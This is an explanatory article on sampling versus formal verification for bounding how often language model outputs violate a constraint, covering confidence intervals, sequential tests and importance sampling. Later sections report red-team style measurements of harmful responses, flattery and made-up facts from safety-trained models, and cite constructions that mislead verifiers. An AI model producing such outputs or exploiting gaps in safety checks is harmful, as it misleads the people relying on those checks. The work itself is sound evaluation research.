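# Formal verification versus sampling for guarantees about the outputs of probabilistic models

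## What the guarantee says: a model, an input, a constraint and a rate

Sampling and formal verification are two ways of establishing how often the outputs of a probabilistic model satisfy a constraint. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs and picks one at random, so a large language model can give a harmless answer to a request on one run and a harmful answer to the same request on the next. In sampling, an evaluator runs the model many times, counts the failures and estimates the failure rate. In verification, the evaluator uses the model's probabilities to calculate limits within which that rate must lie. Both methods lead to a claim that a particular model, on a particular input, violates a particular constraint at no more than a particular rate. Readers can judge the claim only if all four are stated precisely.

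A full claim might concern a toy language model whose weights (the numbers set by training) are unchanged. The model is asked to show every file in the current directory, and it answers with up to five pieces of text, each drawn from its own unmodified probabilities. The probability that the answer contains none of `rm`, `chmod` and `/etc/passwd` is between 0.66 and 0.83, below the required minimum of 0.9.

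### The toy model and the sum behind P

The toy model comes from *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a program that bounds such probabilities by searching through a model's possible outputs. The toy model answers requests with shell commands, the typed instructions that make a computer list, print or delete files. Its vocabulary has sixteen tokens, the units in which a language model reads and generates text, and one of them is an end marker that closes the response. In real models, a token is a word or a fragment of one, and vocabularies can exceed a hundred thousand tokens.

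A forward pass, which is a single run of the model, takes the request and the response so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. For the request to show all files, including hidden ones, the first forward pass gives `ls` (list files) 0.60, `echo` (print some text) 0.15, `rm` (delete) 0.12, `chmod` (change permissions) 0.05, `cat` (print a file's contents) 0.05 and the end marker 0.03. A random draw with these probabilities picks one token, which is added to the response before the next forward pass. This repeats until the end marker is drawn.

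By the product rule, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If `ls` has probability 0.60, `-la` has probability 0.60 after `ls`, and the end marker has probability 5/6 after `ls -la`, then the complete response `ls -la` has probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 5/6 = 0.30. Calculating this for every complete response gives the output distribution, which lists every response the model can give to this input and its probability. These probabilities add up to 1 if generation is certain to end, which a length limit ensures.

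Each complete response then goes to a checker, a deterministic procedure that returns pass or fail. Many papers call it an oracle. The toy checker fails any response that contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd` (a sensitive system file) and passes the rest.

| Response | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | pass |
| `ls` | 0.18 | pass |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | pass |
| `echo` | 0.05 | pass |
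| empty response | 0.03 | pass |
| anything beginning with `rm` | 0.12 | fail |
| anything beginning with `chmod` | 0.05 | fail |
| anything beginning with `ls -la .`, `ls -R` or `cat` | 0.17 | depends on what follows |

The satisfaction probability P is the sum over every response that passes:

P = Σ Pr(response | input), over all complete responses that pass the checker.

The violation probability is p = 1 − P. In the toy example, the five responses known to pass contribute 0.66 to P. The three beginnings in the last row have a total probability of 0.17, but Suresh and colleagues give no probabilities for what follows them, so anywhere from none to all of that 0.17 may also pass. P therefore lies between 0.66 and 0.83, the limits given in the written-out claim.

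P measures only compliance with the constraint. The empty response passes, and so does `echo ~`, which prints the path of the user's home directory but lists no files. A model that refused every request would score P = 1 on this checker.

### What the claim has to fix

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its output distribution, so a guarantee for one version does not carry over to the next. Even a copy that has not been fine-tuned can behave differently, because operators often run models at lower numerical precision than the version used in the calculation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying deployed neural networks, presents constructions that exploit this difference and provably mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. The guarantee must also specify the exact input, which is the whole token sequence the model receives, including any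 instructions an operator places before the user's words. A bound calculated for one wording does not apply to a paraphrase.

Decoding settings, the rules for choosing a token from the next-token probabilities, are easier to overlook. Temperature is the main one. The model computes a score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. The weights and the request stay the same as T changes, but the toy model opens with `rm` or `chmod` 17% of the time at T = 1 and about 4% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the choice becomes greedy, meaning that the software always picks the most probable token. The toy model then always answers `ls -la`, and P is exactly 1.

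Two other common settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p (this p is not the violation probability). With k = 2, only `ls` and `echo` remain at the first step, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, so a response cannot begin with `rm` or `chmod`. A developer who verifies the unmodified distribution and then ships the model with a cut-off has verified a different distribution from the one users sample from. Suresh and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantees to temperature 1.

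Real models show the same sensitivity. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds for each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests changed label at least once across the twenty combinations of temperature and seed. Even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should be deterministic, 5% to 12% changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes these changes to rounding differences on graphics processors and to noise in the judge.

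The length limit determines which responses the guarantee covers. In their tests on real models, Suresh and colleagues stop responses at 16 or 32 tokens and treat a response that reaches the limit as complete. Such a guarantee does not cover an insecure line of code that would have started at token 33.

Nazeri and colleagues list three usual forms of checker: a list of banned words, a trained classifier and a human moderator. Each is a workable substitute for what people care about. The toy word list rejects `echo rm`, which only prints two letters, and any word list passes dangerous commands that its author forgot to include. Classifiers can also disagree with each other. When Larsen had two judge models label the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's labels changed across settings on 32% of requests and the other's on 27.3%. A judge model can even give different labels to identical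 text, and it is then not a checker in the strict sense unless its decoding settings are fixed too. A rate of harmful output is therefore always a rate according to a particular checker.

The last item is the acceptable rate, which cannot be calculated. Suresh and colleagues count an input as risky when P is certainly below a risk threshold τ of 0.9. That standard is lenient, because a user who sends an input with P = 0.9 ten times has a 65% chance of at least one violation.

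### Which constraints a prefix can settle

Once the toy model has generated `rm`, no later token can remove it, so the evaluator can count the full 0.12 as violating the constraint without knowing how any of those commands continue. Suresh and colleagues call this type of constraint prefix-closed. A prefix is any opening stretch of a response, and every prefix of a response that satisfies the constraint must also satisfy it, so if a prefix violates the constraint, every continuation does too.

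A date format works differently. If the response must be a date such as 2024-10-15, the prefix "2024" is not a date but may become one. Failing it immediately would reject good responses, so the evaluator has to wait for the end marker.

Computer scientists made this distinction long before language models. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes two classes of properties for programs that run indefinitely. A safety property forbids some bad thing, and any run that violates it has an identifiable point after which nothing can undo the violation. A liveness property requires some good thing to happen eventually, and no partial run rules that out. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

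The date format splits in this way. The first half requires that every prefix can still grow into a valid date, and a response permanently violates it at the first stray letter. The second half requires that the date is complete when the response ends. Checking only the first half allows early decisions, but it has a different satisfaction probability from the full format, because a response that stops at "2024-10" passes the first half without being a complete date. A length limit makes the two halves slightly less distinct, since a required element still missing at the last allowed token can no longer be added.

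Nazeri and colleagues define their constraint so that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows it. This is automatically true for a word list, but a classifier's score can fall as the text goes on, for instance when a slur turns out to be part of a quotation that the next sentence condemns. Suresh and colleagues therefore change the constraint in their toxicity tests so that a response fails if the classifier gives a score of 0.5 or more to the response or to any prefix of it. Violations then persist by definition, but some responses fail that a reader of the whole text would accept. For insecure code, they assume that a response flagged by their detection rules stays flagged whatever follows.

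### An estimate, an interval or a pair of bounds

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 responses from the toy model and 78 pass. The simplest report is the point estimate, 0.78, which is a best guess with no margin of error. Another 100 draws would probably give a different estimate.

A confidence interval adds that statement. For 78 passes in 100, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.86. The 95% describes the procedure. If many evaluators each drew 100 responses and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain P. Any single interval may miss P, and the evaluator who computed it cannot tell from the interval whether it does.

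Deterministic bounds do not rely on sampling. The limits of 0.66 and 0.83 come from adding up probabilities that the model supplies, so P lies between them with certainty, provided that the deployed model uses those same probabilities. The gap between the limits, here 0.17, equals the unresolved mass, which is the total probability of the responses that nobody has classified yet. Classifying more responses narrows the bounds, just as drawing more samples narrows a confidence interval. However, a confidence interval can miss P by chance even when the evaluator has done everything correctly, whereas deterministic bounds miss it only if an assumption or a calculation is wrong.

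Formal verification works to that second standard. The field developed around proving that programs and circuits meet their specifications, and it judges an algorithm by two criteria, soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* defines an algorithm as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. Practitioners will not give up soundness. An incomplete verifier is still useful because it returns a third answer when its calculation is too coarse to settle the matter. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes this answer as a "don't know" state.

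Traditional verification asks whether a program can ever violate a constraint, such as never deleting a file. A language model at temperature 1 can violate almost any constraint worth checking, because the formula that turns its scores into probabilities uses an exponential, which is never zero. In exact arithmetic, every token therefore has some chance of coming next, and every forbidden response has some chance of appearing. (The toy model's zeros are a simplification.) The useful question is how probable a violation is.

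Verification tools for random systems already work in these terms. *Property Specification*, a chapter in the manual for PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, describes two kinds of question. A user can ask whether a probability meets a limit, as in "is the probability greater than 0.98?", or ask for the probability itself. Deterministic bounds can often answer the first kind without answering the second. The toy model's P lies between 0.66 and 0.83, so it certainly meets a threshold of 0.6 and fails one of 0.9, but deciding whether it meets 0.75 requires further calculation.

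### How scale sets the rate, and what testing can show

The right threshold depends on how often people will use the model. If each use violates the constraint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million and the model is used a million times, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. The expected number of violations is exactly one, but some runs of a million uses contain two or three and about 37% contain none.

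| Number of uses | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

The formula can also be solved for p to find the rate that a developer has to achieve. Keeping the chance of any violation below 1% over a million uses requires a p of no more than about one in a hundred million. Whether a single violation is tolerable depends on the harm it does. One rude reply per million uses is a nuisance, but deleting a file system that often may be grounds for withdrawing the product.

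In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability such software needs, which they took to be a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. If a flight-control program processes ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To keep the probability of failure for the whole mission at 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure per input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

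A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce the expected wait for one failure to about 114 years, but a single failure is weak evidence for a rate.

Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the obstacle. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to published data on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six repairs. If the trend held, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times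 in a trillion. But independence is an assumption, and testing it to the required level takes as long as testing the system would have. At much higher failure rates, where independence could be tested, researchers ran an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

The argument has an exception that partly covers language models. A system that receives inputs rarely in service but processes them quickly can be tested on years' worth of inputs in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. They set the case aside because such systems are seldom real-time controllers. A tester of a language model can also draw responses as fast as the hardware allows, on many machines at once, so the obstacle is the number of responses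 needed rather than the testing time. If violations occur at rate p, the first appears after 1/p responses on average. At a rate of one in a billion, that is a billion responses, and the checker has to process every one.

Littlewood and Strigini published a similar argument in the same year as the NASA paper. Two decades later, their *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) found the basic message still valid. Requirements had, if anything, become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for an earlier plant. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their work, because what a tester can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Cheaper computing had made far longer tests possible, which they thought shifted the doubt from the number of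 tests to the equipment that runs them and the checker that grades them.

That shift affects claims about rare outputs. Suppose the true violation rate is one in a million and the checker wrongly fails one good response in ten thousand. The checker then reports about a hundred false violations for every real one, so the measured rate mostly reflects the checker's errors. Replacing samples with deterministic bounds does not help, because the bounds add up the same checker's verdicts.

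## Sampling the outputs and computing a confidence interval

This calculation assumes that the terms of the claim are fixed and the checker's verdicts are correct. Before generating any responses, an evaluator who wants to bound the violation probability p by sampling chooses the number of draws n and the error probability α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The model then generates n responses, each with fresh random numbers, and the checker labels them. If x responses violate the constraint, the bound can be calculated from x, n and α alone.

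Each draw works like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "violation" with probability p. The number of violations therefore follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(exactly k violations) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. Most distributions in applied statistics only approximate the data. The binomial is unusual, as *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out, because users can often be sure that it describes their data accurately. Independent responses from a fixed model are such a case. The formula stops applying if the software reuses a random seed or returns a stored response, or if the provider updates the model halfway through the test.

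### From a count to an interval

The standard way to turn the count into limits on p comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. Their interval keeps every rate at which the observed count would not be too surprising. The upper limit U is the rate at which x or fewer violations would occur with probability only α/2. The lower limit L is the rate at which x or more would occur with probability only α/2:

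Σ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summing over k from 0 to x,

Σ C(n, k) Lᵏ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summing over k from x to n.

In the toy example, 78 of 100 responses passed, so x = 22. Solving the equations gives L = 0.143 and U = 0.314. Subtracting both from 1 gives an interval for P of about 0.69 to 0.86. Statistical software, such as the Python library SciPy, solves both equations in one call.

The guarantee follows from how the limits are defined. If the true p lies above U, then x is so low that the probability of a count of x or fewer at rate p is below α/2. Counts that low occur in fewer than 2.5% of tests. The same reasoning applies to L, so the interval misses p in at most 5% of tests, whatever p is. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual share of misses is usually smaller.

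When no response violates the constraint, L is 0 and the equation for U has a single term, (1 − U)ⁿ = α/2. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can put the whole error probability on that side, which gives the closed form

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 300 clean draws and α = 0.05, U is 0.99%. The two-sided version, which Nazeri and colleagues use, gives 1.22% for the same data. The evaluator has to choose between them in advance, because someone who uses the one-sided formula after a clean test and the two-sided interval otherwise can be wrong in up to 7.5% of tests while reporting 95% confidence.

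### How many draws a claim needs

Solving the closed form for n gives the number of clean draws that will show the rate to be below a target p:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, showing that the violation rate is below a small p takes about 3/p draws with no violations. Estimating a violation rate of p to within 10% of its value takes far more, about 384 × (1 − p)/p draws at the same confidence. When violations are rare, the evaluator should expect to see about 384 of them in that many draws.

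| Rate p | Clean draws to show the rate is below p | Draws to measure p to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 384,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 384 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 384 billion |

Each response takes one forward pass per token. With a limit of 32 tokens, the 299 draws for a 1% claim take at most about 9,600 forward passes. Three million draws take up to 96 million passes, and the 384 million draws for a measurement take up to about 12 billion.

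The middle column assumes that no draw is a violation, which is likely only if the model is much better than the claim requires. A model with a true violation rate of 0.5% meets a standard of "below 1%", but 78% of 299-draw tests would find at least one violation. A model needs a rate of about one in 2,800 to have a 90% chance of producing no violations in 299 draws. The evaluator can instead plan for a few violations. The one-sided upper limit also stays below 1% with one violation in 473 draws, two in 628 or three in 773. Allowing up to three violations in 773 draws raises the 0.5% model's chance of passing from 22% to 46%.

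### How a correctly computed interval can mislead

The true rate can be above the reported limit even when a test is clean. If p is 1.1%, a test of 300 draws is clean 3.6% of the time, and the evaluator then reports an upper limit of 0.99%. Larger errors are much less likely, since the chance of a clean test falls to 0.23% if p is 2% and to about 0.01% if p is 3%. But the evaluator can't tell these cases apart, because all 300 responses are clean in each. Suresh and colleagues object to sampling partly because of this chance variation, which can lead two runs of the same evaluation to different conclusions about the same model.

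The lower confidence limit stays at exactly zero until a violation appears, so a sample without violations cannot show that a model is capable of violating the constraint. Nazeri and colleagues tested language models on four prompts that asked for dangerous or criminal help, generating about 1,000 tokens for each setting. They found no harmful responses at any setting, so every lower limit was zero. The upper limits ran from 0.038 to 0.284, which by the closed form correspond to between 11 and 95 responses per setting. These results do not establish whether the models can produce harmful responses.

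A single violation can widen the confidence interval, whereas deterministic bounds only tighten as the search continues. After 299 clean draws, the two-sided upper limit is 1.23%. If the 300th response violates the constraint, the upper limit rises to 1.84% and the lower limit rises from zero to 0.008%. The evaluator then needs about 150 more clean draws to bring the upper limit back to 1.23%. The 99% limits in Nazeri and colleagues' test at temperature 1.0 also jumped when its four harmful responses appeared.

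### Normal-approximation intervals near zero

Many evaluations use a simpler textbook formula, known as the Wald interval. With p̂ = x/n as the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that several recent papers on evaluating language models recommend or use the formula. For 0 violations in 300 draws, it returns 0 ± 0, which would mean that the model can never fail.

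Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They picked true rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test sets of each size for every rate, and computed the intervals. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

Results at low rates can be much worse than that average. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 draws and 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one violation, which make up about 15% of all tests. Their upper limit is 0.5006% with 591 draws, just above the true rate, but 0.4997% with 592, so all their intervals then exclude the true rate. As p approaches zero, so does the share of intervals that contain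 it, because nearly every test finds no violations and therefore gives an interval of zero width.

Statisticians disagree about what to use instead because they disagree about what 95% should mean. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval, which corrects the bell-curve formula, and Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution over possible rates, contain it about 95% of the time on average over all possible rates. Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples, and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on a strict guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues give similar advice.

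Average coverage is a reasonable measure for a benchmark on which a model's accuracy could be anything, but a poor one for rare violations, because coverage falls short when the true rate is close to zero. According to Brown and colleagues' calculations, a nominal 95% Wilson interval contains a true rate of 0.1765/n only 83.8% of the time when the number of draws, n, is large. For 300 draws, that rate is about 0.06%. The Bayesian interval in Bowyer and colleagues' sample code does even worse at very low rates. After 300 clean draws, it runs from 0.0084% to 1.22%. If the model violates the constraint once in a million responses, almost every 300-draw test will be clean, and almost every interval will lie entirely above the true rate.

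The upper limits hardly differ. For 300 clean draws, the upper limit of the two-sided interval is 1.26% for Wilson and 1.22% for both the Bayesian interval and Clopper–Pearson. An evaluator who reports only an upper limit after a clean test can use any of the three. Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice for a lower limit, or for a claim that must hold at every possible rate, and some regulators require an exact interval like it.

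### What tools for statistical model checking get wrong

Verification researchers have long used sampling in a method called statistical model checking. A tool simulates a probabilistic system many times, counts the runs that have some property and reports an interval for the property's probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) examined the default methods of these tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, whatever that value is. By that definition, Clopper–Pearson is sound, and the Wald and Wilson intervals are not.

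This is weaker than the soundness that formal verification usually requires, which rules out errors due to chance. Suresh and colleagues mean the stronger sense when they write that sampling-based estimates offer "no sound guarantees". They also compare their program with a sampling method they call sound, and that description is correct in the weaker sense.

Eight tools let the user fix the number of runs, and five of them used a sound method by default. PRISM was among the other three. Three of the five sound tools relied on the Okamoto bound, which sets the number of runs for a margin of ±ε at

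n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

The formula is valid but requires more runs than necessary. For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, it requires 18,445 runs, whereas Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson because it is sound and needs fewer runs.

The results were worse for tools that determine when to stop sampling. Only two of ten used a sound method. Most of the others recompute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson, because the interval is narrower when the sample happens to contain unusually few violations. The rule therefore tends to stop on samples that understate the violation rate.

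They also measured how often the intervals contained the true value on 44 standard test problems, although these concerned average quantities, such as a total cost, rather than pass-or-fail rates. When the interval was recomputed after every run and sampling stopped once it reached a given width, this rate was significantly below the stated 95% on 16 problems. On the worst one, it was 72.3%.

### Stopping when the result looks good

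Evaluators of language models can make the same mistake by hand. If a model's true rate is exactly 1% and an evaluator hopes to show that it is below 1%, each of the plans above (no violations in 299 draws, one in 473, two in 628, three in 773) has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model. But if the evaluator starts with 299 draws and is willing to continue to 473 and allow one violation when the first test fails, the overall chance of a wrong pass is 7.6%. If the evaluator is willing to extend the test twice more, the chance rises to 10.7%, even though the evaluator still reports 95% confidence.

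If an evaluator keeps sampling and computes an ordinary confidence interval after every response, the probability that at least one interval excludes the true rate approaches 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) states the general result that the intersection of all the fixed-sample intervals shrinks to the empty set.

One remedy is to test in two steps. The evaluator allocates part of α to a small pilot sample, uses it to find a rough range for p, and calculates the size of the main sample from that range. Budde and colleagues consider this method sound, but it allows only one planned look at the data.

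A confidence sequence remains valid however many times the evaluator checks the results. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that all of them contain p with probability at least 1 − α. An ordinary interval has that guarantee only for a single sample size chosen in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) proves that covering p at all sample sizes at once is equivalent to covering it whenever the evaluator stops, for whatever reason.

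A running score shows how this can work. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a rate of 1% or more and expects the real rate to be about 0.1%. The score starts at 1. Each clean response multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1%, the expected score after the next draw always equals the current score:

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

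A non-negative score with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and the chance is no higher if the true rate is above 1%. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every draw and, as soon as the score reaches 20, declare with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. That takes 332 clean draws in a row, compared with 299 for the fixed plan. A violation does not end the test, but making up for it takes about 254 extra clean draws. This is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Budde and colleagues also describe.

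A confidence sequence runs a score of this kind against every candidate rate and, in the construction given by *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), keeps the rates whose score is below 1/α. The evaluator may not want to name an expected rate in advance. In that case the score can average over all alternatives equally, and after n clean draws the upper limit is

1 − (α/(n + 1))^(1/n).

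For 300 clean draws this gives 2.9%, compared with 1.2% for the ordinary two-sided interval. Reaching 1% takes 984 clean draws instead of 368. In these examples, being able to stop at any time therefore requires between a tenth more draws and nearly three times as many, depending on how much the evaluator is willing to assume beforehand.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, draws responses to a single input one at a time and updates a confidence sequence until it shows that the violation rate is within a set budget or above it. If the draws run out first, the verdict is "undecided". An input whose violation rate is close to the budget needs many more draws than one whose rate is far above it. The approach is sound, but the paper's formula gives intervals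 that are slightly too narrow for rates near one half, and with enough draws they are certain to exclude the true rate at some point. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same family of tests to whole evaluation sets in which each label is expensive, and keeps the chance of ever making a false rejection below α.

### Testing many inputs at once

When an evaluator computes many 95% confidence intervals, the chance that all of them are correct can be far below 95%. With 300 inputs and a separate interval for each, up to 15 of the intervals will be wrong on average, and the evaluator cannot tell from the data which ones. If each has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly be wrong.

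A confidence bound is less reliable when the developer uses the same samples to choose a system and to compute the bound. Suppose a developer tries 300 wordings of a system's instructions, all with a true violation rate of 1%, and draws 299 responses for each. About 15 wordings will produce no violations by chance. If the developer adopts one of them and reports that it had no violations, the claim that its rate is below 1% is false, even though the calculation for that wording is correct.

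The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of intervals. With α = 0.05/300 for each input, the chance that any interval is wrong is at most 5%, so the developer can safely pick the best. Showing that a rate is below 1% then takes 866 clean draws per input instead of 299, or about 260,000 in total instead of 90,000. Deterministic bounds need no such correction because they have no error probability.

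### The case for sampling

The correction in that example made each interval 300 times less likely to be wrong, but the resulting total of 260,000 draws is less than three times the uncorrected total. The increase is small because the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Ruling out a violation rate above 1% takes 299 draws without a violation at 95% confidence, 459 at 99%, and 2,062 at 99.9999999%. At that last level, the chance of being misled by the sample is one in a billion, which is probably smaller than the chance of a bug in the program that computes a deterministic bound. For claims about rates of 1% or so, the objection that an interval can be wrong therefore has little practical force, since taking about seven times as many draws as 95% confidence requires makes that chance negligible.

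Sampling also requires only the model's responses, not its weights or next-token probabilities, so an evaluator can test a commercial model from outside. The sample reflects the system as it runs, including the temperature, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, numerical rounding and any filter the operator has added. A bound calculated from the model's stated probabilities covers these only if the calculation includes them. The constraint can be of any type, because the checker always receives a complete response.

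The number of samples needed does not depend on how many responses are possible. A model with 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary can produce about 10¹⁶⁰ different sequences of 32 tokens, yet 299 clean draws support the same claim about it as about the toy model, which has sixteen possible responses. Memory use does not grow either, because the evaluator can discard each response after checking it. Budde and colleagues report that, in competitions between verification tools, sampling easily beats tools that explore every state of a system if the rules accept statistical guarantees.

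Showing that violations are rare still takes many draws. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999999% requires seven times as many draws without a violation, but lowering the bound on the violation rate from 1% to one in a million requires ten thousand times as many. To need fewer draws, an evaluator has to change what the model generates, for instance by importance sampling, which makes violations more frequent and then corrects the estimate for the change.

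## Estimating violations too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose a developer has retrained the toy model so that only one response in a million contains `rm`. Measuring that rate to within 10% would take 384 million ordinary draws. If an evaluator also has an altered version of the model in which half of all responses contain `rm`, importance sampling can give a more precise estimate from a thousand draws from the altered version.

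The evaluator draws n responses from the altered model and runs the checker on each. For every response that violates the constraint, the evaluator calculates the probability of that exact response under both models and divides one by the other:

weight = Pr(response | input, target model) / Pr(response | input, altered model).

Responses that pass count as zero. The estimate of p is the sum of the weights divided by n.

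If the altered model produces `rm` commands in the same proportions as the target, each has a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. About 500 of the 1,000 responses have this weight, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million. Its 95% margin of error is about 6% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need a billion responses for the same precision.

The altered model produces `rm` 500,000 times as often as the target does, but each occurrence is weighted as 1/500,000 of a violation. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals p. This requires only that the altered model can produce every violation that the target can.

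An ideal altered model would produce only violations, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would equal p, so one draw would give the exact answer. But building that model requires already knowing every violation and its probability. Real altered models only approximate it, and their errors compound with length because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. For a 32-token response, the weight is 0.003 if the altered model gives each token 20% more probability than the target does, and about 1,260 if it gives each token 20% less.

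Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs about e^D draws in a fairly general setting, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution is from the one of interest. For rare events, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) calculates D by comparing the sampling distribution with the target's violations alone. In the toy example, e^D is a million for ordinary sampling and 2 for the altered model. The paper also restates a bound showing that, unless the weights vary very widely, an estimate from far fewer than e^D draws will probably be much too low. The evaluator can't calculate D beforehand, because it depends on violations that nobody has found yet.

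### Random inputs and random responses

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed an earlier version of the problem, asking how often a randomly generated input would make a model output a particular token. They ran their models at temperature 0, so each input had only one possible output and the randomness came from the input.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested several methods on small models of one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per estimate, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, gave the best estimates.

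Wu and Hilton also tried methods that do not need to find an input that produces the token. These methods fit a probability distribution to values inside the model and calculate how much of it lies in the region that would lead to that token. They were less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. They can help when importance sampling fails because its search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but one can estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

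When the input is fixed, only the response is random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to this case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and used a judge model to check the responses. They first took one greedy response to each request, then 10,000 ordinary samples at temperature 1.

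| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For each target, they then made an altered version that was more likely to give harmful responses. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the altered version's next-token probabilities with the target's, or let the target take over after the opening tokens. They chose these settings separately for each target, using a tenth of the requests, and then applied them to all the requests.

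Most estimates from 1,000 weighted draws per request were close to those from 10,000 ordinary draws. Angell and colleagues report that weighted sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws overall, and that 500 draws can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in response to harmless questions. The advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

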